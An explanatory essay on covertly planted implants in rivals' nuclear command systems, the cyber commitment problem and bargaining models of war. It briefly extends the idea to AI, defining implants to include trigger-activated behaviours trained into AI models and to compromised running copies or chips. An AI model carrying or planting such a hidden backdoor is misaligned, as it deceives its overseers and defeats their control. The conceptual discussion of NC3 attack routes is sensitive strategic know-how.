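# Secretly Planted Compromise of a Rival's Forces and the Risk of War

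## What it means to compromise an opponent's forces in advance

Pre-positioned compromise means placing hidden access or a hidden flaw inside an opponent's forces before a conflict, for use during it. Suppose one of two hostile nuclear-armed states keeps fifty missiles in silos, and its leaders believe that a launch order would reach the crews within minutes. Some years ago, the other state planted malicious code in the network that carries such orders. The code has lain dormant since, but in a war it would block the order, preventing a launch. Only the state that planted the code knows this. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes the extreme version of such an attack, in which the victim finds out only when it tries to launch.

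The example is invented, and public evidence for anything like it is thin. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. They cite a technical malfunction in 2010 that cut the US Air Force off from a squadron of 50 nuclear-armed missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes, and argue that a cyberattack could have done the same. They may be right, but an attacker would also need the fault to occur on the right day, last long enough, and go undiscovered by the victim beforehand. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, take the danger very seriously but still list intelligence, planning and control among the hurdles to turning a technical possibility into a usable weapon.

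An implant is the thing that is planted, which may be malicious code, an altered chip or part, or a behaviour trained into an AI model to appear only on a particular trigger.

Most preparation for war happens at home. A state can design, build and test a missile on its own territory, and can aim it at one enemy as easily as at another. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that much of the work of hacking, by contrast, has to take place inside the opponent's network, because the attacker must learn that network's layout and tailor the code to it. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months if not years of reconnaissance and would have been useless against North Korea's. The US Defense Department defined this practice in 2010 as preparation of the environment, and included in it steps to secure access or control "during anticipated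 hostilities". A state that starts this work only once a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late, so an implant that matters in a crisis will usually date from peacetime, when planting it may have looked like a precaution with little downside.

### The parts of a nuclear command system

Most of the writing on this subject concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, centres and procedures that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay divide NC3 into four segments, and an implant could do a different kind of harm in each.

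| Part of NC3 | Its work | What an implant there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors (satellites, radars) | Detect missile launches | Hide a real attack or show a false one |
| Command centres | Bring the data together and let leaders order a launch | Insert a bogus order or suppress a real one |
| Weapons (bombers, land-based missiles, submarines) | Receive, authenticate and carry out orders | Spoil the launch or the guidance |
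| Communications | Link the other three | Read, corrupt, delay or block messages |

The whole system must meet what Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the "always-never" criteria. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order, and must never go off otherwise. The code in the opening example defeats the first demand. The two demands also conflict, because each safeguard against an unauthorised launch is another thing an attacker might jam. Acton gives the example of electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which a state may remove if it fears that hackers could use them against it.

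Attackers can compromise a system by routes other than a network connection. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that manufacturers make many digital components outside secure foundries, so malware could enter during fabrication. Someone could tamper with infrared missile-plume sensors before the military receives them. A supplier's employee who has passed the background check could add code to a part during assembly, and an operator could let malware in deliberately or through carelessness. Nuclear systems also depend on things that defence officials do not control, such as the civilian electric grid. Cutting a network off from all others helps, though Acton warns that it does not eliminate the risk.

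Where an implant is hidden affects how long it keeps working after the victim discovers it. Software is easier for the defender to fix, and engineers needed only weeks to patch the flaws that Stuxnet used. But Gartzke and Lindsay allow that a wirelessly activated implant deep in hard-to-reach hardware might outlast the crisis in which the victim finds it.

### Disabling a force without destroying it

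An implant disables a missile temporarily but leaves it intact, possibly without any sign, whereas an air strike on a silo destroys the missile and the victim will normally know about it.

Acton finds the idea of a "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an opponent's NC3 fanciful. Given enough time, a state could find analogue or even non-electronic ways to transmit an order, and some states may have already prepared them. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button" that works better on some command systems than on others, since nuclear states probably run several overlapping ones.

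A pause in the opponent's ability to launch gains the attacker little on its own. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that the opponent will recover, expect an attack and hurry to restore that ability, and that its repairs will spoil much of the intelligence on which the intrusion relied. The attacker can therefore use the implant only once, so it makes military sense mainly as the opening of a larger attack, where even a short delay can be very valuable. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, describes how some weapons slow the victim's warning, decisions and messages, which gives other weapons time to destroy the missiles and bombers. The first step also involves few targets. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with the delivery systems themselves.

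Hidden access of this kind is therefore worth most to a state that already has the forces to exploit the pause. Lindsay reaches the same conclusion from the attacker's side, arguing that a state that risks breaking into an enemy's NC3 will want insurance in case the operation fails or is discovered, and that the best insurance is its own nuclear arsenal.

### Why a victim cannot tell spying from preparation

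Acton defines cyber espionage as collecting data from a system without otherwise damaging it, and a cyberattack as undermining the system's operation, usually by corrupting data or making them unavailable. Both begin with someone breaking in, hiding, and mapping the network. An intruder who came to read files can use the same access to wipe them, with no change that the defender would notice beforehand. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the operation behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, the first of two that hackers caused there, may have started as espionage and only later become an attack.

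A defender who finds an intrusion has some clues to the intruder's intentions, but Buchanan and Cunningham regard none of them as reliable. A burst of traffic between the implant and its controllers might mean that an attack is near, and a clumsy intrusion might mean that the intruder put speed ahead of stealth. Access to a power station's controls suggests sabotage, because they hold few secrets worth stealing. Working out what a piece of malware can do may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even proof that the code could only spy would not rule out an attack, Acton notes, because the intruder could send something worse through the same hole until the defenders find and close it.

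Even an intruder with harmless intentions would struggle to reassure its rival. If it explained which networks it had entered and why, the rival could then remove it. A promise never to use the access for an attack would be hard to believe, because the intruder could later change its mind.

Outsiders have to infer the purpose of intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, treat its work as both a long-running espionage campaign and preparation to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan. When Microsoft described the group in 2023, it had only "medium confidence" that the group was preparing for disruption. The US intelligence agencies have since been more direct. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes their annual threat assessment as describing a campaign to "preposition access on critical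 infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict". The activity is current, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports on research that traces a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks.

Leaders who must quickly judge who is behind an intrusion can get it wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. John Campbell, the general in charge of information operations on the Joint Staff, feared for the deployment of forces. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, recalled that the government "assumed" Iraq was behind the break-in, but the culprits turned out to be teenagers.

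Even a state that correctly guesses an intrusion is only for spying may not be much reassured. Spying on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might reveal where it has sent its mobile missiles, which an attacker would want to know. Acton points out that a state that hides its launchers from satellites seldom learns whether the camouflage has worked, whereas one that discovers spying in its command network knows that some of its defences have failed.

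Buchanan and Cunningham report that academic studies, using records of past incidents, surveys and simulations, find little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. They also point out that this evidence is weak for the case that matters here, a military crisis between great powers, because none had occurred in the preceding two decades and surveys and simulations reproduce such a crisis poorly.

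### Deterrence, and how a crisis can break it

Deterrence by retaliation tries to prevent an attack by threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. The state making the threat does not need to be able to stop the attack, but its opponent must believe that it can inflict the harm, that it is willing to run the risk, and that its threat applies only to a particular set of actions.

A threat to retaliate will not deter an attacker who can destroy the means of carrying it out in a first strike. Strategists therefore emphasize second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. States seek it by spreading their weapons across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, so that some will survive. Few need to survive, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. If both sides have a secure second strike, neither can expect to gain by starting a nuclear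 war. But surviving weapons must still receive an order, so a fault in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could prevent retaliation however varied the weapons are.

Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems to limit its ability to retaliate. The United States openly says it would try to limit the damage it suffered in a nuclear war, and analysts believe Russian doctrine includes a similar idea. In practice, this would mean destroying as many weapons as possible before they were launched and shooting down the rest. An implant that delays the victim's response would help with both. Experts disagree on whether counterforce would work against a large arsenal. Acton argues that the danger exists either way, because a state that believes counterforce might work will still be frightened.

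That fear matters most in a crisis, by which Buchanan and Cunningham mean a confrontation over vital interests, with little time to resolve it and a sharply increased risk of war. Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to strike first during a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, recall the standard Cold War argument that vulnerable weapons reduce this stability because they invite attack. A state that expects to lose its missiles may also feel that it must use them first, which is called use-or-lose pressure. Press lists less drastic steps that a worried state may take to protect itself: raising the alert level, sending missiles out of their bases, or authorising lower commanders in advance to use weapons, which is called predelegation. These steps raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch,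 and some of them can look to the other side like preparations to fire.

Use-or-lose pressure requires the victim to know or suspect that something is wrong, and in the opening example the first state suspects nothing. The danger there comes from brinkmanship, another feature of nuclear crises, in which each side raises the shared risk of disaster to make the other back down. The usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves loses, and if neither swerves both are likely to die. No sane leader can credibly threaten national suicide, but a leader can take steps that make a catastrophe somewhat more likely and wait for the other side to back down. Gartzke and Lindsay read the Berlin and Cuban missile crises this way. Both sides knew how much harm was possible but not which of them would tolerate more risk.

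A secret implant removes that shared knowledge. The first state still thinks a collision would ruin both, so it expects the second to swerve. The second thinks it would escape with much less damage, so it sees no need to swerve.

### The question

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a hidden advantage of this kind makes war more likely because its holder cannot reveal it without losing it. They call this the cyber commitment problem. Their argument is open to doubt, since access to a well-guarded command system is very hard to obtain, and a victim who discovers an implant might become more cautious instead of more aggressive. Lindsay lists twenty-one ways in which cyber operations could push a crisis towards nuclear use and considers all of them very unlikely, but rates this one the most dangerous.

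The further question is whether the same thing would happen between AI systems in conflict. The implant might sit in a rival's running copies, in the chips they run on, or somewhere in the supply chain behind both.

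## Gartzke and Lindsay's argument that hidden access undermines deterrence

Gartzke and Lindsay wrote *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* as a working paper in 2016, and the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published it in 2017. Both are generally sceptical of warnings about cyberwar, arguing that hacking rarely achieves much by itself and mostly adds a little to the power of states that are already strong. They make an exception for attacks on an opponent's nuclear command system (NC3). Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them, but an implant usually has to stay secret to work, and Gartzke and Lindsay think this combination is dangerous.

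### Why a state can show its nuclear weapons

Most kinds of military strength lose some of their value when an enemy learns about them. If a battle plan leaks, the enemy can move its defences to meet the attack, and a new aircraft becomes less dangerous as opponents learn what it can and cannot do. Nuclear missiles lose much less. Intercepting every warhead is all but impossible, so an enemy that knows exactly how many missiles it faces still cannot protect its cities. Soviet leaders were secretive about most military matters, but they paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and journalists and let satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases.

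Gartzke and Lindsay credit this openness with some of the peace between the superpowers. They rely on a theory that treats war as failed bargaining. Because war harms both sides, two states that agree on how a war would end can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. If they disagree, each may insist on more than the other will concede, and they find out which of them was wrong only by fighting. Displaying weapons openly can settle much of the disagreement in advance.

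The openness was never complete. Mobile launchers are hard to count from space, and missile defences or counterforce plans can leave both sides unsure how many warheads would arrive. This uncertainty hardly matters between two large arsenals, since either side would suffer terribly on any plausible estimate, but it matters more for a state with a dozen warheads. Its rival might hope to destroy all of them, which gives the state a good reason to hide where they are and perhaps how many it has. Gartzke and Lindsay set the problem aside by assuming that both sides would agree on the balance of power if there were no hacking, however unequal their arsenals were. They admit that this is a strong assumption, and it is least plausible for the small nuclear states that worry them most.

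### Why it cannot show an implant

An implant is usually a clandestine capability, meaning it loses most or all of its value once the opponent learns of it. Hackers rely on flaws that the defender would have closed if it had known about them. When Gartzke and Lindsay were writing, a zero-day, which is a flaw still unknown to the software's makers, could sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market but was worth almost nothing after disclosure. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers countered it within weeks.

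Secrets of this kind also cause problems in ordinary warfare. In 1941 the United States did not know that Japan could attack its fleet at Pearl Harbor. Japan could not gain leverage in negotiations by revealing the plan, because the United States would have dispersed the fleet, and no American promise to leave the ships there would have been credible. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the military commitment problem.

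The cyber commitment problem is an extreme version of the ordinary commitment problem. An attacker cannot reveal its access without losing it, because the victim cannot credibly promise not to fix the flaw. If the victim could bind itself to leave the flaw unfixed, the attacker could reveal its access. Both sides would then agree about who was stronger and could bargain on that basis.

If the attacker makes a threat without revealing details, the enemy will probably take it for a bluff, because any state can claim to have broken into an enemy's command system. To convince the enemy, the attacker would have to describe the access in enough detail for the enemy to find it. Other covert threats do not have this weakness. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of the bombing of Cambodia, which Richard Nixon could use to send a private message to other governments because knowing about the bombers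 was not enough to stop them.

Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that hacking is better for winning a war than for warning an opponent, and that the reverse is true of nuclear weapons. They allow some exceptions, such as a reputation for skilled hacking, which may discourage serious challenges in general even if the state cannot use any particular intrusion as a threat during a crisis. The United States probably gained some deterrence this way from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. But it had wanted neither disclosure, and many officials condemned them for spoiling methods that had taken years to develop.

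Some access also remains usable after it is disclosed. Ransomware gangs announce themselves, and a victim may pay because paying is cheaper than rebuilding its systems. A hardware implant that outlasts the crisis could give the state that planted it similar leverage. The severity of the commitment problem therefore depends on how quickly the victim could make repairs.

### How the two sides come to disagree

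In the opening example, one state has fifty missiles and its rival has secretly blocked the launch orders. In a crisis, the first state will demand the terms that fifty working missiles would justify. The rival will offer only what it would concede to a state that could not retaliate. Lindsay describes this as closing the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. The rival may still be willing to concede something to avoid war, but the first state would reject its best offer as far too low. Some acceptable settlements might remain if the rival's advantage were slight, but probably not if it were decisive.

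Even if the first state notices its rival's unusual confidence, it cannot reliably tell whether that confidence comes from hidden access or is a bluff. A rival without any hidden access could act just as confident, and states in a nuclear crisis have good reason to bluff.

Widespread knowledge that such implants are possible would not help much. Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear states to realise gradually that their forces may be vulnerable, and think this could even make them more careful. But states would begin with the same general suspicion whether or not their networks contained an implant, so a state whose missiles will not launch would underestimate its vulnerability.

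Hidden access can undermine deterrence even if the attacker has no aggressive purpose. Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, considers states that keep such access only to reduce the number of warheads that would land on their own cities if deterrence failed. Lindsay accepts that having this option may be reasonable or even desirable. But during a crisis, before deterrence has failed, the access makes the attacker firmer without making the victim more cautious, so this precaution can help cause deterrence to fail.

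Gartzke and Lindsay do not think hacking NC3 makes nuclear war likely. They write that it slightly increases a risk that is still minuscule, and that even a slight increase deserves attention when the harm would be so great. They also softened their wording between the two versions. The working paper's abstract refers to operations that "make war more likely", while the published article's refers to a higher risk of miscalculation during a brinkmanship crisis.

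### Hidden attacks and visible ones

Most earlier writing dealt with attacks that the victim notices. Gartzke and Lindsay cite, for example, *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"* (2011) by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala. They also quote his warning about a state that faces "a sudden burst of holes in its vital warning and response systems". Use-or-lose pressure might then lead the state to strike first instead of waiting to retaliate after an attack.

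Cimbala later argued that cuts in American and Russian arsenals since the Cold War, though welcome for other reasons, had made the combination of cyber and nuclear attack more alarming. An attacker facing fewer missiles has a better chance of stopping enough of them to matter. Cimbala's *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (2022) still emphasises misperceptions, faulty communications and hasty judgements.

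Gartzke and Lindsay agree that a visible attack on a state's nuclear forces could frighten it into striking, but they point out that the discovery might instead persuade the state to compromise, because it would learn that a war would go worse for it than it had thought. A state that does not know its forces have been weakened has no such reason to hold back, so they regard the hidden attack as the greater danger.

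Lindsay developed this reasoning in the 2019 list of twenty-one routes from cyber operations to nuclear use. The cyber commitment problem is the only route that rests entirely on rational calculation. Most of the others require panic, confusion or some other error, which a calm leader might avoid. Staying calm helps less when an implant is hidden, because each leader is already acting sensibly on the information available. By contrast, Lindsay does not consider it strictly rational to launch missiles for fear of losing them, because the enemy would retaliate and a state that has just learned how weak it is should find negotiation more attractive.

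Two other routes on the list might be rational under further assumptions. In one, either side may rush to destroy the other's weapons while it still controls its own. In the other, an attacker may rush because it is losing its access. Once a war begins, networks suffer damage and the enemy switches to procedures it has kept in reserve, so an implant may stop working. The attacker can therefore face use-or-lose pressure as well as the victim.

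Lindsay's view of visible attacks depends on the victim believing that a concession would end the danger. If its leaders think the intrusion is the start of an attack that will come anyway, they have nothing to gain by conceding. Some governments have also said they would not wait to be attacked. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, cites a 2022 North Korean law that threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if the state judges that a deadly attack on important strategic targets is near. A leader who found a foreign implant in the launch system might well make that judgement. Discovery may sometimes calm a crisis, but it would be rash to rely on this with a government that has threatened to strike first.

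### Six possible outcomes

Gartzke and Lindsay work out what should happen in a brinkmanship crisis under six combinations of conditions. The attacker either has or has not compromised the defender's NC3, and the defender either does or does not detect a compromise. A defender that detects one may or may not be able to mitigate it by removing the implant or working around it. The defender can also raise a false alarm when no intrusion has taken place.

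| | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Defender detects nothing | Deterrence | War |
| Defender detects a compromise but cannot mitigate it | Bluff, or use-or-lose | Coercion, or use-or-lose |
| Defender detects a compromise and mitigates it | Spiral | Spiral |

If there is no implant and no alarm, both sides judge the balance of power correctly and deterrence holds. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this where the defender guards its networks so well that rivals are reluctant to try planting anything. They suggest that this may have been the case during the Cold War, and perhaps in US-Russian relations when they wrote. But they are not very confident, because the United States had a secret Cold War programme, Canopy Wing, for disabling Soviet command.

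Gartzke and Lindsay use the label "war" for a real compromise that the defender has not noticed, meaning that war becomes more likely, not certain. The state with fifty missiles begins the crisis in this position. The attacker may also overestimate what its implant can do, which Lindsay treats as a separate danger with the same effect on bargaining. This could end worse, since the attacker would strike expecting little retaliation and might face a great deal.

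If the first state's engineers find the code halfway through the crisis but cannot remove it in time, the rival can admit to planting it without losing its advantage, so the commitment problem largely disappears. The first state learns that it is weaker than it thought and may accept worse terms, an outcome Gartzke and Lindsay call coercion. Because the rival's advantage will end when the engineers finish their repairs, it would have to move quickly and back its demands with forces that the first state can see.

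Any settlement the hacking state obtains may not last, because the state whose missiles were disabled could repudiate the deal as soon as they work again. Lindsay adds that a state that has backed down once and then repaired its network will enter the next crisis less trusting and more determined. It will also have allowed for the possibility of hacking, so if it still confronts its rival, it is probably willing to run very high risks.

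The same discovery could lead to nuclear war if frightened leaders decide to use the missiles before they lose them. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the pressure to launch to be greatest when the defender has found only part of the problem. In the example, the engineers might find the code in one communication link, and the leaders might order an immediate launch over the others without knowing that the rival has blocked those too. The launch would fail, but the rival might detect the attempt and strike. It might even strike before the attempt, because it can foresee that the defender may panic.

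A false alarm can produce much the same behaviour. If the defender wrongly believes that someone has disabled its missiles, the rival can exploit this fear by claiming responsibility. The rival may even have planted misleading evidence to create the fear. If the bluff succeeds, the rival wins concessions that its real strength would not have earned. If it goes wrong, the defender may panic and launch its missiles, which still work.

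Gartzke and Lindsay predict a spiral of growing hostility after the defender has mitigated the compromise, even though the two sides again agree about the balance of power, which one might expect to restore deterrence. The defender now knows that its rival was preparing to disable its nuclear forces, and it will interpret the rival's later actions in that light. A false alarm can start the same spiral even though the rival did nothing. Coercion and bluffing may also start it, after the temporary advantage has gone.

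Gartzke and Lindsay derived these outcomes from theory, and secrecy about both hacking and nuclear command leaves very little evidence to test them against. They leave out domestic politics and the psychology of individual leaders, though they accept that both matter. The table includes only one attacker, but two states might each have access to the other's forces. Both could then enter the crisis overconfident, each relying on missiles the other had disabled.

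### The rivalries most at risk

Gartzke and Lindsay are most worried about a strong state facing a weaker nuclear-armed one, and their main example is the United States and North Korea. The stronger state has the skill to break into the weaker one's systems, and the weaker one may not notice. A small arsenal also makes the attempt more tempting, because stopping a few warheads from launching for a short time at the right moment might prevent most of the damage, whereas enough of an arsenal of thousands may survive any attack to destroy the attacker's cities. The weaker state may be willing to go very close to the brink of war because it believes its few weapons are enough to make the other side back down.

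Gartzke and Lindsay applied this argument to North Korea in Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (2017), after *The New York Times* reported a covert American programme to interfere with the country's missiles. They saw some logic in sabotage that slowed the growth of the arsenal, but they were more concerned about access meant to stop a real launch during a crisis, because the tools that would help the United States win a war would also make war more likely.

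In pairs such as the United States and China, the stronger side will almost certainly break in as a precaution, but its opponent has a reasonable chance of noticing. The opponent may also try some intrusions, if only for reconnaissance, and the stronger side will probably find them and become alarmed. Coercion, use-or-lose pressure and spirals are therefore more likely here than against a weaker defender.

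The danger is lower between evenly matched states. India and Pakistan may have defences weak enough to tempt each other, but perhaps neither has the skill to exploit them. Gartzke and Lindsay still consider a crisis between the two countries dangerous for other reasons, including the short time to make decisions and Pakistan's willingness to strike first. They expect deterrence to be most stable between two strong states, such as the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because each can defend its networks well.

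The ranking implies that a large lead in hacking has both benefits and risks for the United States. Most states will probably leave American NC3 alone because they respect American skill. But the lead also makes the United States more likely to have hidden access to a weaker opponent's forces, which makes that opponent more likely to misjudge a crisis.

Later versions of the argument rank the risks in much the same order. In 2019 Lindsay again ranked North Korea and the United States highest, along with a possible future confrontation between Israel and a nuclear-armed Iran, and rated the risk for the United States, Russia and China as moderate. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a book chapter that restates the argument, still describes the United States and North Korea as particularly worrisome.

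Some of the facts behind the ranking have changed. In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay wrote that North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them, but it has since tested intercontinental missiles. A larger arsenal is harder to disarm, which should make an American first strike less attractive. But it also gives the United States more damage to prevent by striking first and makes North Korean leaders more confident in a crisis, so the overall effect is unclear. Gartzke and Lindsay also described Chinese hacking as less refined than that of the leading powers, which now looks dated given how patient the Volt Typhoon hackers were.

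### Effects on allies

Many states rely on a nuclear-armed ally to deter attacks on them, an arrangement often called a nuclear umbrella. If a rival has secretly disabled the ally's weapons, the protected state may provoke its enemies because it believes it is safe under an umbrella that Gartzke and Lindsay describe as "actually full of holes".

If the protector itself holds the hidden advantage, it will run risks that look reckless to an ally that does not know why the protector is confident. The ally may become alarmed, quarrel with the protector and take its own steps to stay safe.

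The protector could reassure its ally by telling it about the hidden access, but anyone who learns the secret might reveal it. Lindsay notes that the Soviet Union learned from a spy in NATO about an American programme against its nuclear command, and then changed its communications protocols.

### How sure the attacker must be

An attacker will stand firm only if it trusts its implant to work. Schneider argues that this trust depends heavily on the layout of the victim's network, which most of the earlier literature overlooked. In a centralised network, a few large hubs handle most of the traffic, with few routes around them, so an attacker can be fairly sure that disabling one hub will have wide effects. States may still choose this design because it is efficient and easy to control.

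Schneider expects centralised networks to create the strongest incentives for a deliberate nuclear strike, especially where the nuclear network is separate from the conventional one, so the attacker knows which it is hitting. A network with many small hubs and alternative routes leaves the attacker less certain and so less tempted. Its owner may also be less certain about the network's weaknesses, and Schneider thinks this complexity raises the risk of inadvertent or accidental nuclear use. If Schneider is right, Gartzke and Lindsay's argument should apply best to states with simple, centralised command systems.

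Schneider also complains that much of the literature rests on unfounded assumptions about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. Researchers have found little link between past cyber attacks and escalation, but they can only count the intrusions that somebody discovered. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about undiscovered intrusions, so the record cannot settle the matter. Wargames can include hidden access, and one wargame study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), draws attention to the danger of misplaced confidence.

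## The argument in numbers: when a secret advantage causes bargaining to fail

Gartzke and Lindsay rely on a theory of failed bargaining whose best-known form comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Even a state that expects to gain more from a war than it spends would be better off getting the same result without fighting. An explanation of war must therefore show what stopped the two sides from settling.

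Fearon finds two reasons why even rational leaders can fail to settle a dispute without war. A state may know something about its own strength or determination that its opponent does not, and have reason to hide or exaggerate it. Or two states may see a deal that suits them both but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Some disputes are also over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne, but Fearon thinks states can usually solve this by adding money or concessions on other issues.

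The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real conflict. A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 0.1 as the cost of war. Each side therefore expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.4, so the bargaining range for A's share is between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

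Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize. The same number of deaths therefore counts as a smaller cost in a dispute over national survival than in one over fishing rights. As a result, the same implant could cause bargaining to fail when the stakes are vital but not when they are minor.

### A secret gain larger than the costs of war

Suppose A hides an implant in B's forces that raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. A now expects 0.8 from war and will not settle for less. B doesn't know about the implant and still expects 0.4 from war, so it will not give A more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, so they fight.

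If B believes A's chance of winning is p but it is really p′, A demands at least p′ − cA and B concedes at most p + cB. Bargaining must fail if A's minimum demand is larger than B's maximum concession. This happens when p′ − p, the secret rise in A's chance of winning, is larger than cA + cB, the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the rise is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.2, so bargaining fails.

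| A's real chance of winning | Least that A accepts | Most that an unaware B concedes | Shares for A that avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no implant) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Only 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | None |

A smaller secret gain leaves some deals that both sides would accept. If A's real chance of winning is 0.6, A can demand just under 0.6 and B will agree. But if B makes the final offer, it will offer 0.4, thinking that this is all A could get by fighting, and A will refuse because it expects 0.5 from fighting. So a large secret gain causes war whoever makes the offer, while a small one does so only if the offer comes from B, which doesn't know about the gain.

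B goes to war expecting a payoff of 0.4, but its true expected payoff is zero, because its costs cancel out the value of its 0.1 chance of winning. If B had known its true odds, it would have preferred any share at all to fighting. A deal giving A 0.9 would have left each side 0.1 better off than war.

### When the victim suspects an implant

A state that knows about hacking will not assume its forces are sound. Suppose B thinks there is a probability q that A has the implant, and B can make one final offer, after which A must accept or fight. B has two offers worth considering. An offer of 0.4 is just enough to satisfy A if A has no implant, and leaves B with 0.6. But if A has the implant, it will refuse and fight, and B will end up with nothing on average. An offer of 0.8 satisfies A in either case and leaves B with 0.2.

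The low offer is therefore worth 0.6 × (1 − q) to B, and the high offer is worth 0.2. The two are equal when q is 2/3. When q is below 2/3, B offers 0.4, and war follows if the implant is real. If B's suspicion is accurate, the probability of war is then q. When q is above 2/3, B offers 0.8 and there is no war.

Suspicion therefore does not help prevent war unless it is strong. Even if B thinks an implant slightly more likely than not, it makes the same offer as if it had never considered the possibility. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, calls the underlying calculation the risk-return trade-off. The side making the offer accepts some risk of war because the concessions needed to remove it may be unnecessary.

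The threshold depends on how much the implant raises A's chance of winning. The low offer saves B that rise (0.4) if there is no implant, but loses B the summed costs of war (0.2) if there is one. B therefore makes the low offer as long as q is below g/(g + c), where g is the rise and c is the summed costs. If the implant adds only 0.1, the threshold falls to 1/3. A more powerful implant makes B more reluctant to concede, because B would have to give up more to satisfy a stronger opponent.

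In a longer negotiation, B might infer something about A's strength from its behaviour, since a state with an even chance of winning would hardly turn down half the prize. Fearon doubts that leaders reason this way. If secret strength had often decided wars, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from an opponent's stubbornness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's determination. Secret capabilities may seldom have mattered much, or leaders may miss the clue, in which case B would probably attribute A's confidence to obstinacy or bluff.

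### Why A cannot simply tell B

Suppose q is 0.3 and A announces that it has an implant. If B believed this, it would raise its offer from 0.4 to 0.8. But then A would also gain by making the announcement when it had no implant, so B learns nothing from it and still offers 0.4. Fearon proves more generally that if making an announcement does not itself leave a side worse off, and the side that hears it does not choose its demands at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same as they would be without the announcement.

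A could prove its claim by showing B the code. B would then remove it, A's chance of winning would fall back to 0.5, and B would offer 0.4. Even if A could dictate the terms at that point, it would get no more than 0.6. Since A expects 0.8 from a surprise attack, it prefers to keep the code secret and fight.

Revealing the implant can be better for A than attacking if much of the advantage survives disclosure, as it might with the hard-to-reach hardware implants that Gartzke and Lindsay treat as an exception. Suppose disclosure lowers A's chance of winning only from 0.9 to 0.75. B would then expect 0.15 from war, so it would accept a demand of almost 0.85, which is more than the 0.8 A expects from attacking. If A makes the final demand, it will reveal the implant whenever disclosure reduces its chance of winning by less than the two sides' combined costs of war.

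Consistent with this condition, Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could be duplicated and if the adversary may not be able to counter it. An ordinary software flaw doesn't meet the second criterion, because the adversary can patch it once it is revealed.

David Lindsey (2015; not Gartzke's co-author) is more optimistic about disclosure in general. In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, he argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove their strength without giving up much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. The example shows that states can benefit from revealing some secrets, but it doesn't help much with implants, because Russia could not cancel the treaty after reading it, while a rival that learns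 of an implant may be able to remove it.

To escape the problem, A would need B to be able to verify the secret without being able to act on it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which two generals inspect each other's bases and negotiate. A pill controls what they can later remember, so neither can use what he saw to plan an attack.

Japan faced a problem like A's before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims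 about the quality of Japanese troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work. Fearon concludes that the resulting disagreement about relative power was a major cause of the war.

### When disclosure does not bring peace

In the examples so far, B would have made a deal if it had known the truth. But an implant can also create a commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when both states are fully informed.

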